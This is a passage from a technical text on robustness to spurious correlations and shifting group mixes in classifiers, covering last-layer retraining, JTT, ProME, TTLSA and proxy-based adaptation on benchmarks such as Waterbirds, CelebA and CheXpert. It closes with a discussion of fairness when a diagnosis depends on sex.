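
The discarded landbirds could still have taught the network what birds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, therefore use all the data to learn features and balanced data only to decide how much each feature counts. A typical network computes a list of features, and its last layer adds them up with a weight for each. The method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), has three steps:

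1. Train a network on all the training data in the ordinary way.
2. Take a small held-out set with group labels and subsample it to equal groups.
3. Keep the features fixed and fit a new last layer on the balanced set, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

They repeat the last step with ten random balanced subsets and average the results. As an example of how the new layer can change a prediction, suppose an image shows a waterbird on land. With the old layer, the bird's features add 2 to the "waterbird" score and the background's features subtract 3, so the total is −1 and the network predicts "landbird". If the background's weight in the new layer is a fifth of what it was, the total becomes 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and the network correctly predicts "waterbird".

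This works only if the network has learned the bird's features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a version of Waterbirds whose training set had no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images but 94% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background. A network trained with balanced backgrounds got 94.7% on the grey images. So the first network had learned the birds' features almost as well, but its predictions on normal images relied too heavily on the background.

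These networks were pretrained on many photographs, which may have helped. Networks trained from scratch on artificial images gave similar results, except when a simple digit always matched the class. In that case, they didn't learn the harder feature well, which was whether the image also showed a car or a truck. They did learn it well when the digit was wrong in just 1% of images.

The next table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues took the group DRO results from earlier work.

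| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% / 74.9% | 94.2% / 92.9% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.3% / 46.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 65.9% | 82.1% / 74.7% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% / 55.6% | 87.2% / 70.1% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

DFR performs about as well as group DRO but needs group labels only for the held-out set, which has 1,199 images in Waterbirds. The last layer is also quick to fit and has only one setting to tune.

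The last layer should be fitted on images that the network was not trained on. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared last layers fitted to the same features with balanced training images and with balanced held-out images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% with the training images and 92.5% with the held-out ones. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images compared with 56 in Waterbirds, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%. A likely reason for the gap on Waterbirds is that the network has memorized the 56 waterbirds on land, so its features for them look better than its features for new ones.

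Retraining only the last layer can't fix everything. When an image's texture and shape conflict, networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify it by texture, and they follow shape only 21% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images stripped of their usual texture raised that figure to 34%, while training a whole network on them gave 81%.

### Finding the groups from early mistakes

If nobody has labelled the groups in the training data, a network's mistakes may reveal them. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) trains an ordinary network for a limited time and collects the training examples the network gets wrong. It then trains a second network, counting each of those examples several times. The assumption is that a network learns the shortcut first, so its early mistakes are mostly examples where the shortcut fails.

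*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified kind of network learns a spurious feature faster than the core feature if the spurious feature is common and stronger. According to the paper, a single score per example, such as its loss, can't measure both features at once.

On Waterbirds, the list of mistakes included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. The numbers below for all four groups are rough estimates from the published rates. The last column shows the mix if each mistake counted 50 times, a weight chosen here for illustration.

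| Group | Training images | Mistakes | Original share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 21% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 20% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 14% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 44% |

JTT therefore rebalances the groups without knowing them. More than half of the mistakes are waterbirds on water, where the shortcut works. They are probably on the list because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every mistake with a random image from the same group lowered accuracy only to 86.0%, so the mix of groups matters more than the particular images.

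On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, but not when it trained for many fewer or many more. Updating the list every 10 passes during the second round lowered worst-group accuracy to 77.1%. Frequent updating may also explain why a related method, which always emphasizes the examples with the highest current loss, reached only 75.9%. The examples it emphasized shifted back and forth between groups.

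JTT's published worst-group accuracies are 86.7% on Waterbirds, 81.1% on CelebA, 72.6% on MultiNLI and 69.3% on CivilComments. On average, JTT closes three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. But the gain largely disappeared when Idrissi and colleagues tuned all methods equally thoroughly. JTT then averaged 74.1% over the four datasets, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training and 76.2% for class reweighting.

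JTT also needs group labels for validation, so that it can be tuned for worst-group accuracy. Tuning it for average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. But a few labels can be enough. On Waterbirds, JTT got 86.9% with only 119 labelled validation images and 76.0% with half as many.

### From clusters to ProME

Clustering is another way to find groups. On tabular data, Kim and colleagues' clusters did almost as well as the true groups, with an average worst-group accuracy of 72.6% compared with 73.7%. But the clusters failed when a model trained on census data from one state was tested on data from another. Using the true groups fixed this, which suggests that the clusters didn't match the groups in the evaluation.

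ProME, from August 2026, finds groups by comparing each example with the average of its class. It first trains a network briefly and averages the features of each class into a *prototype*. Every example then gets a margin:

margin = similarity to its own class's prototype − similarity to the other class's prototype

A waterbird on land should have a low margin, because its background resembles that of most landbirds. ProME splits the training set at the median margin and continues training with penalties on differences in loss between the two halves. It saves several versions of the network during this training and gives each a new last layer, fitted on group-balanced validation data as in DFR. It then keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation data.

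Worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The average, 87.0%, is 3.1 points higher than that of the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. About three quarters of this lead comes from CivilComments. Wang and colleagues took the other methods' results from the original papers instead of rerunning the methods under the same conditions.

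Their controlled tests suggest that the split contributes little to the final result. Only 5% of Waterbirds training images have an unusual background, so even a perfect split would leave them at 10% of the low-margin half. Four variants of the first stage differed by 12.2 points in worst-group accuracy before the new last layer, but by only 1.25 points after it. The variant without penalties ended at 90.7% and the one with them at 90.3%. Saving several versions seems more useful, since it raised accuracy on CelebA from 86.9% to more than 89%.

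### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

Nearly all of these results depend on group labels in the validation data. Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, focusing on the case where no groups are labelled. Methods that normally balance groups therefore had to balance classes instead. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and repeated the best one three times, training over 10,000 models in total.

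Ordinary training had an average worst-group accuracy of 59.9%, and JTT was about the same at 60.1%. Group DRO, applied to classes, reached 64.5%. DFR was best at 66.2%, and retraining the last layer on class-balanced training data reached 66.1%.

The gains were concentrated in a few datasets. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%. On MultiNLI, no method beat ordinary training by more than half a percentage point. On Living17, where the test subclasses don't appear in training, the best method raised accuracy from 27.7% to 33.1%.

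On Waterbirds, DFR used the validation set, which contains a much larger share of birds on unusual backgrounds than the training set. It therefore benefited from a better group mix even without group labels, an advantage most real applications wouldn't offer. DFR got 89.0%, while retraining the last layer on class-balanced training data gave 76.3%.

To find out which part of a network needs balanced data, Yang and colleagues balanced the data separately for learning the features and for fitting the last layer. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, for the four types of shift described earlier:

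| Type of shift | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

In the first two rows, the network has learned useful features through ordinary training but combines them badly, so training a new last layer is enough. Yang and colleagues conclude from the third row that ordinary training does not always produce good enough features, because a network that rarely sees an attribute value may not learn the features it needs for those examples. In the last row, the training data contains no examples of the new attribute values to balance.

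The third row is weaker evidence than it looks. Without group labels, the experiment could balance only the classes, which does not correct an imbalance of attributes within them. MultiNLI, which Yang and colleagues classify as pure attribute imbalance, already has equal classes. When Kirichenko and colleagues balanced its groups and trained a new last layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%. The features from ordinary training were therefore good enough for a large improvement once group labels were available.

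Later work mostly supports retraining the last layer. In the ProME experiments, it nearly eliminated the differences between ways of learning the features, and Kirichenko and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which ordinary features were highly competitive with those from group DRO. But *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) provides some contrary evidence, reporting significant gains on several benchmarks from penalizing spurious information in the features.

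### Choosing a model without group labels

Training produces many candidate models, with different settings and stopping times, and someone has to pick one. Yang and colleagues compared several selection criteria that need no group labels. The table shows how many points of worst-group test accuracy each one loses, on average across six datasets, compared with an oracle that always picks the best candidate.

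| Criterion | CelebA | CheXpert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 15.0 |

The class with the lowest accuracy is a good guide to the worst group because it often contains that group. The CelebA model discussed earlier correctly classified 86.5% of blond women and 40.3% of blond men, or 83% of blond people overall. Its accuracy on everyone else was 98%, so the gap between the classes was a sign of a problem, though it didn't show how badly the model did on blond men.

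Idrissi and colleagues found that their methods lost 10 to 24 points without group labels in the validation set, but they had selected models by average accuracy. Selecting by worst-class accuracy avoids most of that loss on these benchmarks. It would be less reliable if a rare group were spread evenly over all classes, because no class would then have unusually low accuracy.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) criticizes many evaluations for assuming that the validation set identifies every relevant group, since some groups may be unknown in advance.

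### Better worst-group accuracy, worse precision

A model with high worst-group accuracy may still produce many false positives. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case *precision*, where precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct.

This happens among the men in CelebA's test set, of whom 180 are blond and 7,535 are not. The ordinary model correctly labels 73 of the blond men and wrongly labels about 30 others blond, so its precision among men is 73 / 103, or 71%. A model with 88% accuracy on each group would correctly label 158 blond men but wrongly label about 904 others blond. Its worst-group accuracy would be more than twice as high, but its precision among men would be 15%.

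Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the sizes of the groups, but precision depends on them heavily. If a positive prediction leads to a biopsy, a hospital needs to know both measures.

### Are equal groups the right target?

Training on equal groups is a compromise for when future group proportions are unknown. If the proportions won't change, relying on the attribute can be an advantage. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a regression model that doing so can reduce the loss on new data from the training population. Equal training groups may be unnecessary even for someone who wants good accuracy on every group.

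Pan and colleagues study this with the model described earlier, in which a classifier receives noisy measurements of a reliable and an unreliable attribute. A linear classifier gives the second measurement a relative weight τ and adds a constant b. Its accuracy in a group is then

Φ( (m₁ + s · τ · m₂ + y · b) / √(m₁ + τ² · m₂) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly the measurements reveal the two attributes. The class y is +1 or −1, and s is +1 if the second attribute matches the class and −1 if it doesn't. Pan and colleagues set m₁ and m₂ to 2. Balanced training then leads to τ = 0 and b = 0, and the accuracy in every group is Φ(√2), or 92.1%.

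In a grid of 117,649 training mixes, the balanced mix had an average accuracy of 0.921 over the four groups. The 90th percentile was 0.918, so about a tenth of the mixes came within 0.3 percentage points of the balanced one.

Some unequal mixes are exactly as good. If 90% of waterbirds and 90% of landbirds are on water, the background carries no information about the bird. With equal classes, the best classifier ignores it, just as with balanced groups. A weak correlation also does little harm to the average. For equal classes, the formula gives these results:

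| Attribute matches the class | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 60% | 92.0% | 90.6% |
| 65% | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| 70% | 91.5% | 88.5% |
| 95% | 84.1% | 70.9% |

A mix at the 90th percentile can therefore be 2.5 points worse for the worst group. The model also assumes unlimited data. A real network might not learn to recognize waterbirds on land if they make up only 5% of a small training set, even if the background is uninformative.

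The same model gives a rule for deciding which groups to collect next:

1. Estimate m₁ and m₂ from the results of a trained network.
2. Calculate how the average accuracy over groups would respond to small changes in the class shares and in the share of each class whose attribute matches.
3. Change the mix slightly in the direction where accuracy rises fastest, and repeat.

If the estimates are unreliable, a team can use a cruder version of the rule, based only on whether each share should go up or down. Either version can give the team more options than aiming for equal groups. For example, a training set might contain 1,000 waterbirds, 900 of them on water, and 1,000 landbirds, 500 of them on water. Making the groups equal would mean replacing 400 waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land, which may be hard to find. Replacing 400 landbirds on land with landbirds on water would also remove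 the correlation between bird type and background.

Pan and colleagues tested the idea on variants of Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and UrbanCars, a set of car images with varying backgrounds. They trained networks on 343 mixes per dataset, and many unequal mixes did as well as the balanced one or better. They then started from three mixes and changed the data step by step. Accuracy averaged over groups improved faster when they followed their rule than when they moved straight towards equal groups. They chose these three mixes because the model predicted a clear difference, so the advantage will often be smaller from other starting mixes.

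The rule can also set the target for resampling. In one test on Waterbirds images, oversampling rare groups until all groups were equal gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, while oversampling towards the rule's target gave 54.1%. For undersampling, the paper reports worst-group accuracies of 83.7% with equal groups and 84.8% with the rule's target. But it also reports an average over groups of 77.7% for undersampling to equal groups, and an average can't be lower than the worst group's accuracy. The 83.7% and 77.7% may have been swapped, in which case the rule's advantage in the worst group would be about seven percentage points instead of one.

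When only the last layer was retrained, an unequal mix chosen by the rule maintained DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. This could save effort when examples of one group are expensive to label. The rule requires group labels and an estimate of how easily the network detects each attribute, and the calculations get harder as attributes are added. It also maximizes the average over groups, and Pan and colleagues have no general proof that this helps the worst group.

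## Adapting predictions to a new mix of groups

Aiming for equal groups makes sense while the future population is unknown. Once a classifier is in use, its unlabelled inputs contain information about the new group mix. The methods for estimating class prevalence can estimate this mix too, after one change to what the classifier predicts.

### Label shift over pairs

As noted earlier, subpopulation shift over class-attribute pairs is label shift with the pair (y, z) as the label. Sun and colleagues built a method on this, called *Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation* (TTLSA):

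1. Train a model to predict the pair. For Waterbirds, it outputs four probabilities instead of two.
2. Calibrate the probabilities on held-out labelled examples.
3. Estimate the new mix q(y, z) from unlabelled deployment inputs with EM, as for class prevalence.
4. Multiply the probability of each pair by q(y, z) / p(y, z) and rescale.
5. Add up the results for each class:

q(y|x) = Σ_z q(y, z|x)

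The earlier Waterbirds calculation used only steps 4 and 5, with a known mix. The method needs attribute labels for the training examples but not for the deployment inputs, and it works on a new population without retraining.

In step 1, Sun and colleagues apply logit adjustment to the pairs to make the network less likely to learn a shortcut that works only for the common pairs. They then convert the network's probabilities back to the training population by multiplying each pair's probability by its share of the training data, and calibrate the result.

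The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of attributes, and with few inputs the estimated share of a rare pair can be zero by chance. Sun and colleagues therefore allow a prior that works like adding imaginary inputs to every pair's count. With 64 real inputs and one imaginary input for each of four pairs, every estimated share is at least 1/68, or about 1.5%.

EM can't separate two groups that belong to the same class and have the same distribution of inputs. This doesn't harm the class predictions, because the probability of the class depends only on the two groups' combined share.

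### The invariant classifier as a special case

Much research on spurious correlations aims for an *invariant* classifier, whose error rate stays the same when the attribute mix within the classes changes. TTLSA can produce one if the user replaces the estimated mix with an artificial one in which class and attribute are independent:

q(y, z) = p(y) · p(z)

This works under an extra condition, which Sun and colleagues call *pure spuriousness*. The input must contain some features e whose distribution within each class doesn't depend on the attribute. Once e and the attribute are known, the rest of the input must also carry no further information about the class. For a bird pasted onto a background, e is the appearance of the bird. The likelihood then splits into p(x|y, z) = p(e|y) · p(x|e, z), and the posterior for the artificial mix is

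q(y|x) ∝ p(y) · p(e|y) · Σ_z p(z) · p(x|e, z)

The sum is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The rescaled probabilities then depend on the bird and not on the background.

The condition fails for a kitchen alarm that sounds when there is fire or steam. The class is fire, the attribute is steam, and the only input is whether the alarm sounds. If fire and steam are independent and each is present half of the time, two thirds of alarms mean fire, so the best rule is to treat every alarm as a fire. That rule is wrong whenever there is steam without fire, so its error rate depends on how often this happens. Making class and attribute independent doesn't produce an invariant classifier here, because the alarm has no feature that responds to fire alone.

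Sun and colleagues consider pure spuriousness more plausible for rich inputs such as images, where the class and the attribute can leave separate traces.

### A toy case with shape and colour

An invariant classifier loses any information the attribute could add. To see how much this matters, suppose there are two equally common classes and two clues, shape and colour. Shape indicates the right class 75% of the time in every population. Colour agrees with the class at a rate a, which varies between populations. The two clues are independent within each class.

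Shape multiplies the odds of the class it points to by 3, and colour multiplies the odds of the class it points to by a / (1 − a). When they point to different classes, Bayes' rule favours the class with the larger factor. At a = 0.9, colour's factor is 9, so a classifier trained on that mix always predicts the class colour points to. If a falls to 0.1, this classifier is right only 10% of the time.

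The invariant rule always follows shape and is right 75% of the time. The adapted rule follows colour when a is above 0.75, reads colour the opposite way when a is below 0.25, and follows shape in between. Its accuracy is

max(0.75, a, 1 − a)

| Colour agrees with class (a) | Trained at a = 0.9 | Invariant | Adapted | AUC of adapted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 75% | 90% | 0.945 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.844 |
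| 0.6 | 60% | 75% | 75% | 0.788 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 0.750 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 75% | 75% | 0.788 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 75% | 90% | 0.945 |

The invariant rule has an AUC of 0.75 throughout. The adapted rule's accuracy doesn't improve until colour becomes the stronger clue. But its AUC improves as soon as colour carries any information, because even a weak clue helps to rank inputs that have the same shape.

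The adapted rule depends on a, which we can estimate without labels. Shape and colour point to the same class when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in a fraction 0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.25 + 0.5a of inputs. If they point to the same class in 30% of the new inputs, the estimate of a is 0.1, with a standard error of about 0.11 for 64 inputs and 0.04 for 512.

The reliable clue thus substitutes for the missing labels. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) similarly uses predictions from stable features to guide the use of unstable ones in a new population. It also assumes that the two kinds of features are independent within each class.

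### Coloured digits and chest X-rays

Sun and colleagues tested TTLSA on Colored MNIST, where the two classes are the digits 0–4 and 5–9 and every digit is red or green. In training, 95% of images followed the same pairing of colour and class. Across the 21 test populations, the correlation between colour and class ranged from perfect in one direction to perfect in the other.

The AUC of ordinary training fell steadily as the test mix moved away from the training mix, while training on equal groups gave a nearly flat line. TTLSA gave a U-shaped curve that touched the flat line where colour and class were unrelated, much like the last column of the toy table. TTLSA came closer to a version that was given the true mix when it had 512 unlabelled images than when it had 64.

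The second test used CheXpert, which has 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The class was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the attribute was the patient's sex, and the two were as strongly correlated in training as in the coloured-digit test. The model was a linear classifier on features from a network pretrained on other X-rays. The three curves had the same shapes as before. Without calibration, the gap between TTLSA and the version given the true mix was much larger, so calibration seems to matter mainly for estimating the mix.

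Sex was an easy shortcut for a classifier here because it was easier to recognize than effusion (fluid around the lungs). Linear classifiers on the same features reached an AUC of 0.973 for sex and 0.861 for effusion. Frontal X-rays often show breasts, which are easier to see than the fluid.

In both experiments, the researchers created the shift by changing how often each pair occurred, so the distribution within each pair stayed the same. The results show that the method works when its assumption holds, but two real hospitals might differ in other ways.

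### Results on the standard benchmarks

The next table gives the average accuracy Sun and colleagues measured on the usual test sets, with group DRO and subsampling to equal groups as baselines.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Equal groups | TTLSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 95.9% | 94.7% | 93.4% | 95.6% |
| Waterbirds | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| MultiNLI | 82.7% | 81.2% | 72.2% | 82.6% |
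| CivilComments | 88.0% | 84.5% | 79.6% | 85.0% |

CelebA and MultiNLI have little or no shift between training and test, so there was almost nothing to adapt to. Waterbirds has a large shift, and TTLSA scored two points higher than ordinary training there. Most of the gain came from birds on unusual backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 87.7% for waterbirds on land and from 90.3% to 93.6% for landbirds on water.

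On CivilComments, TTLSA did worse than ordinary training. Sun and colleagues point out that the largest group became even more common in the test set, and that the ordinarily trained model had learned features suited to that group. TTLSA's adjustment for the new mix couldn't make up for this advantage.

TTLSA recognized about 71% of toxic comments, compared with 52–55% for ordinary training, but accuracy on harmless comments fell from about 96% to 87–92%. Most comments are harmless, so average accuracy was lower. A correct adjustment should maximize average accuracy, so the estimated mix or the calibrated probabilities may also have been wrong.

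Adapting to the new mix doesn't protect the worst-performing group. On MultiNLI, accuracy on that group was 56.6% with TTLSA and 67.4% with ordinary training. Sun and colleagues report good worst-group accuracy, including 88.4% on Waterbirds and 76.3% on MultiNLI, but for the logit-adjusted model before adaptation. A user has to choose between targeting the actual mix and targeting one with equal groups.

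TTLSA also needs attribute labels for training, and these can be expensive. Sun and colleagues removed most of them and replaced them with another model's predictions. With 94% of the labels missing, average accuracy on Waterbirds was still 95.1%. On CivilComments, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.4% and worst-group accuracy from 79.3% to 66.6%, although they conclude that accuracy barely drops.

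### When the attribute is known in deployment

A hospital usually knows the age and sex of its patients, so it doesn't have to infer them from an X-ray. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, show that the correction then becomes simpler:

q(y|x, z) ∝ p(y|x, z) · q(y|z) / p(y|z)

The correction depends only on the prevalence of the disease within each attribute value. If only the share of old patients changes, no correction is needed, as in the earlier example where the classifier received the patient's age.

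In their example, half of the patients are over 40. The prevalence falls from 20% to 10% among younger patients and rises from 40% to 50% among older ones, so the overall prevalence stays at 30%. A correction for class prevalence alone would therefore leave the predictions unchanged. But a patient whose X-ray implied a 50% chance of disease in the training population now has a 31% chance if younger and a 60% chance if older.

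Teisseyre and Mielniczuk estimate q(y|z) by fitting a regression model with EM. On synthetic data and hospital records, their method achieved higher balanced accuracy than label-shift methods, particularly when the overall prevalence hadn't changed.

*Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment* (2023) used the same kind of correction but needed to know the prevalence for each attribute value at each hospital. In *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the prevalence from unlabelled inputs instead. Their method also accepts continuous attributes, such as exact age, for which it would be impossible to list every pair of label and attribute value. During training, they randomly replace the attribute with a placeholder so the model learns to predict without it.

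### Groups that nobody has recorded

Sometimes nobody has recorded the relevant groups even in the training data. Patients' incomes may affect both their health and what their medical records look like, but hospitals rarely collect them. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call a change in the mix of such groups *latent subgroup shift*. If u is the unrecorded group, the correct posterior in deployment is

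q(y|x) ∝ Σ_u p(y|x, u) · p(u|x) · q(u) / p(u)

A group here can contain both ill and healthy people, unlike a class-attribute pair, so the formula includes the probability of illness within each group. Suppose that, based on their record, a patient has a 30% chance of having a low income. For this record, the probability of illness is 80% if the patient has a low income and 20% otherwise, so the overall probability is 38%. If the share of low-income patients rises from 10% to 90%, this patient's chance of having a low income rises from 30% to 97%, and the probability of illness rises to 78%.

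If the training data includes the groups, their new shares can be estimated in the same way as class prevalence. If it doesn't, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues rely on two further variables in the training data:

- A *concept* is something through which the input affects the class. For a patient's raw medical record, it might be a physician's summary. Within a group, the rest of the record must add nothing to the summary.
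- A *proxy* is a noisy sign of the group, such as the region where a patient lives. Within a group, the proxy must be unrelated to the input, the concept and the class.

These variables reveal the groups through two tables, both limited to patients with the same concept value. Table A counts how often each kind of input occurs with each proxy value, and table B counts only the ill patients. Each table is a sum of contributions from the groups. Within a group, illness is unrelated to the input and the proxy once the concept is fixed, so B contains the same contributions as A, each multiplied by that group's illness rate.

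An *eigendecomposition* of A⁻¹B, which finds the directions in which the matrix only stretches or shrinks vectors, can separate the contributions. The stretching factors are the groups' illness rates, and the directions show how common each proxy value is in each group. Solving linear equations then gives the remaining quantities in the formula. The groups come out in an unknown order, which doesn't matter because the formula sums over them.

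This works only if the input and the proxy each have at least as many possible values as there are groups. The groups must also differ in their illness rates, and every group in deployment must occur in training. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous inputs and proxies. In practice they often use a neural network that represents the group as a hidden variable, because the tables become unmanageable when the input has many dimensions.

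The tests of these methods used simulated data with two groups. One group's share rose from 10% in training to 90% in deployment, and the proxy was very noisy.

| Method | AUC in deployment |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 |
| Covariate shift correction | 0.33 |
| Label shift correction with the true prevalence | 0.68 |
| Latent groups, network without the assumed structure | 0.67 |
| Latent groups, network with the assumed structure | 0.81 |
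| Latent groups, with the groups known in training | 0.92 |
| Training on labelled deployment data | 0.92 |

The network helped only when its structure reflected the roles of the concept and the proxy. A version based on eigendecomposition did worse than ordinary training when the proxy was this noisy, but it helped when the proxy was better.

The simulation favours the method, because the data satisfied all its assumptions and the researchers chose a setting where ordinary training would fail. With real data, researchers usually cannot test the assumptions because they cannot see the groups.

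### Adapting without recovering the groups

Recovering the hidden groups is difficult and not always necessary. In *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024) instead look for a *bridge function*, which assigns a number to each combination of proxy and concept. The average of these numbers over similar patients must equal those patients' illness rate.

Consider patients with the same concept value and two kinds of X-ray. Among those with the first kind, 26% live in poor neighbourhoods and 23% are ill. Among those with the second, 74% live in poor neighbourhoods and 47% are ill. The bridge function h must satisfy two equations:

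0.26 · h(poor) + 0.74 · h(rich) = 0.23

0.74 · h(poor) + 0.26 · h(rich) = 0.47

The solution is h(poor) = 0.6 and h(rich) = 0.1. If half of the patients with a certain X-ray at a new hospital live in poor neighbourhoods, their illness rate is 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 35%. Calculating this rate doesn't require knowing the patients' incomes or how closely income matches neighbourhood. The same h works at both hospitals because those relationships stay fixed within each income group.

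The new hospital must supply concepts and proxies for its unlabelled patients. Tsai and colleagues' method can also work without concepts if it has labelled data from several populations with different group mixes, and there are at least as many populations as groups.

They tried both versions on chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, with the task of recognizing clear X-rays, meaning those with no abnormal finding. In the training population, 10% of women and 90% of men had a clear X-ray. The patient's age was the proxy, and the radiologist's report was the concept. As the association between sex and clear X-rays changed, the version with concepts recovered much of the accuracy of a model trained on the new population. This test is easier than most real applications, though, because the labels came from the radiologists' reports, so a hospital that had such reports could extract the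 labels directly.

The version with several populations was unsuccessful. It had only two training populations, and they were similar: 10% of women's X-rays were clear in one and 20% in the other. Tsai and colleagues suggest that using more populations, or more varied ones, might have helped.

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs only one extra source of information, either a proxy or data from several populations. A network predicts the proxy through a narrow layer with one output per hidden group, which forces it to sort the inputs into groups. The method then trains a separate last layer for each group, estimates the new group mix with BBSE, and reweights the groups. The theory requires each group to have some inputs that almost certainly belong to it.

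They tested this on US census data. In three of the five tasks, the minority group's share rose from 5% in training to 95% in the test set. In the other two, the mix of states changed. The table gives accuracy after the shift.

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Bridge function | Inferred groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 67.0% | 65.4% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Public health coverage | 77.6% | 76.2% | – | 80.9% |
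| Long commute | 55.2% | 49.2% | 55.9% | 65.8% |
| Income | 80.5% | 80.7% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Same address as last year | 75.5% | 74.5% | 65.7% | 75.8% |

Group DRO was given the true groups in training and still did worse than the method that inferred them, because it can't adapt to the new mix. The comparison with the bridge function is less fair because that method requires both a proxy and several populations, and Prashant and colleagues replaced whichever was missing with random noise. The proxies for health coverage and commuting were also artificial.

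A proxy may be too crude to tell all the groups apart. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an expert who rates the build quality of drones but gives several manufacturers the same rating. The paper merges groups that the proxy can't distinguish and proves that the correct predictions can still be determined if the training populations mix the merged groups in sufficiently different ways. The proof also requires the merged groups to account for the differences in outcomes, which is hard to check.

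Their algorithm chooses which examples to get proxies for and uses a few labelled examples from deployment. On data about premature infants, its mean squared error under the largest shift was 0.067, compared with 0.110 for the bridge function and 0.086 for ordinary training that included the few deployment labels. Under the smallest shift, the bridge function was slightly better. The infants' medical details were real, but the hidden groups, proxies and outcomes were simulated, so the method's practical value is still unclear.

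In related work that goes beyond prediction, *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) uses proxies to estimate the effect of an intervention in a new population where nobody has observed its outcomes.

### Should a diagnosis depend on the patient's sex?

Few people would object to a classifier that uses a digit's colour to help identify it. Using a patient's sex to help make a diagnosis is more controversial, even if it improves accuracy on average.

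Sun and colleagues defend such uses, since they regard a patient's demographic group as real evidence when an X-ray is ambiguous. A classifier that can recognize both sex and disease from an X-ray can adjust to hospitals with very different patients, which they say can benefit all groups.

Sun and colleagues contrast this with a 2022 paper by Glocker and colleagues, *Risk of bias in chest X-ray foundation models*, which warns that features from pretrained X-ray models may contain information about sex and age, which can bias the diagnosis. Sun and colleagues accept that rules on equal treatment may forbid the use of such attributes, but they reply that these rules often exist to make models work well in populations of different composition, which adaptation also does.

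The toy case shows why both sides have a point. Let the classes be "ill" and "healthy", and replace colour with sex. At a = 0.9, suppose 90% of men and 10% of women are ill. The adapted rule then diagnoses every man and no woman:

| Accuracy among | Shape only | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 75% | 90% |
| Ill women | 75% | 0% |
| Healthy women | 75% | 100% |
| All men | 75% | 90% |
| Ill men | 75% | 100% |
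| Healthy men | 75% | 0% |

Both sexes benefit on average from the adapted rule, but it misses every ill woman and falsely diagnoses every healthy man. It therefore violates *separation*, a fairness criterion that the rule based on shape satisfies, under which predictions don't depend on sex among people with the same true condition. This example is extreme, but adaptation can also shift errors between groups in real data. On CelebA, TTLSA raised accuracy for blond men from 40.3% to 47.4% and lowered it for blond women from 86.5% to 80.2%.

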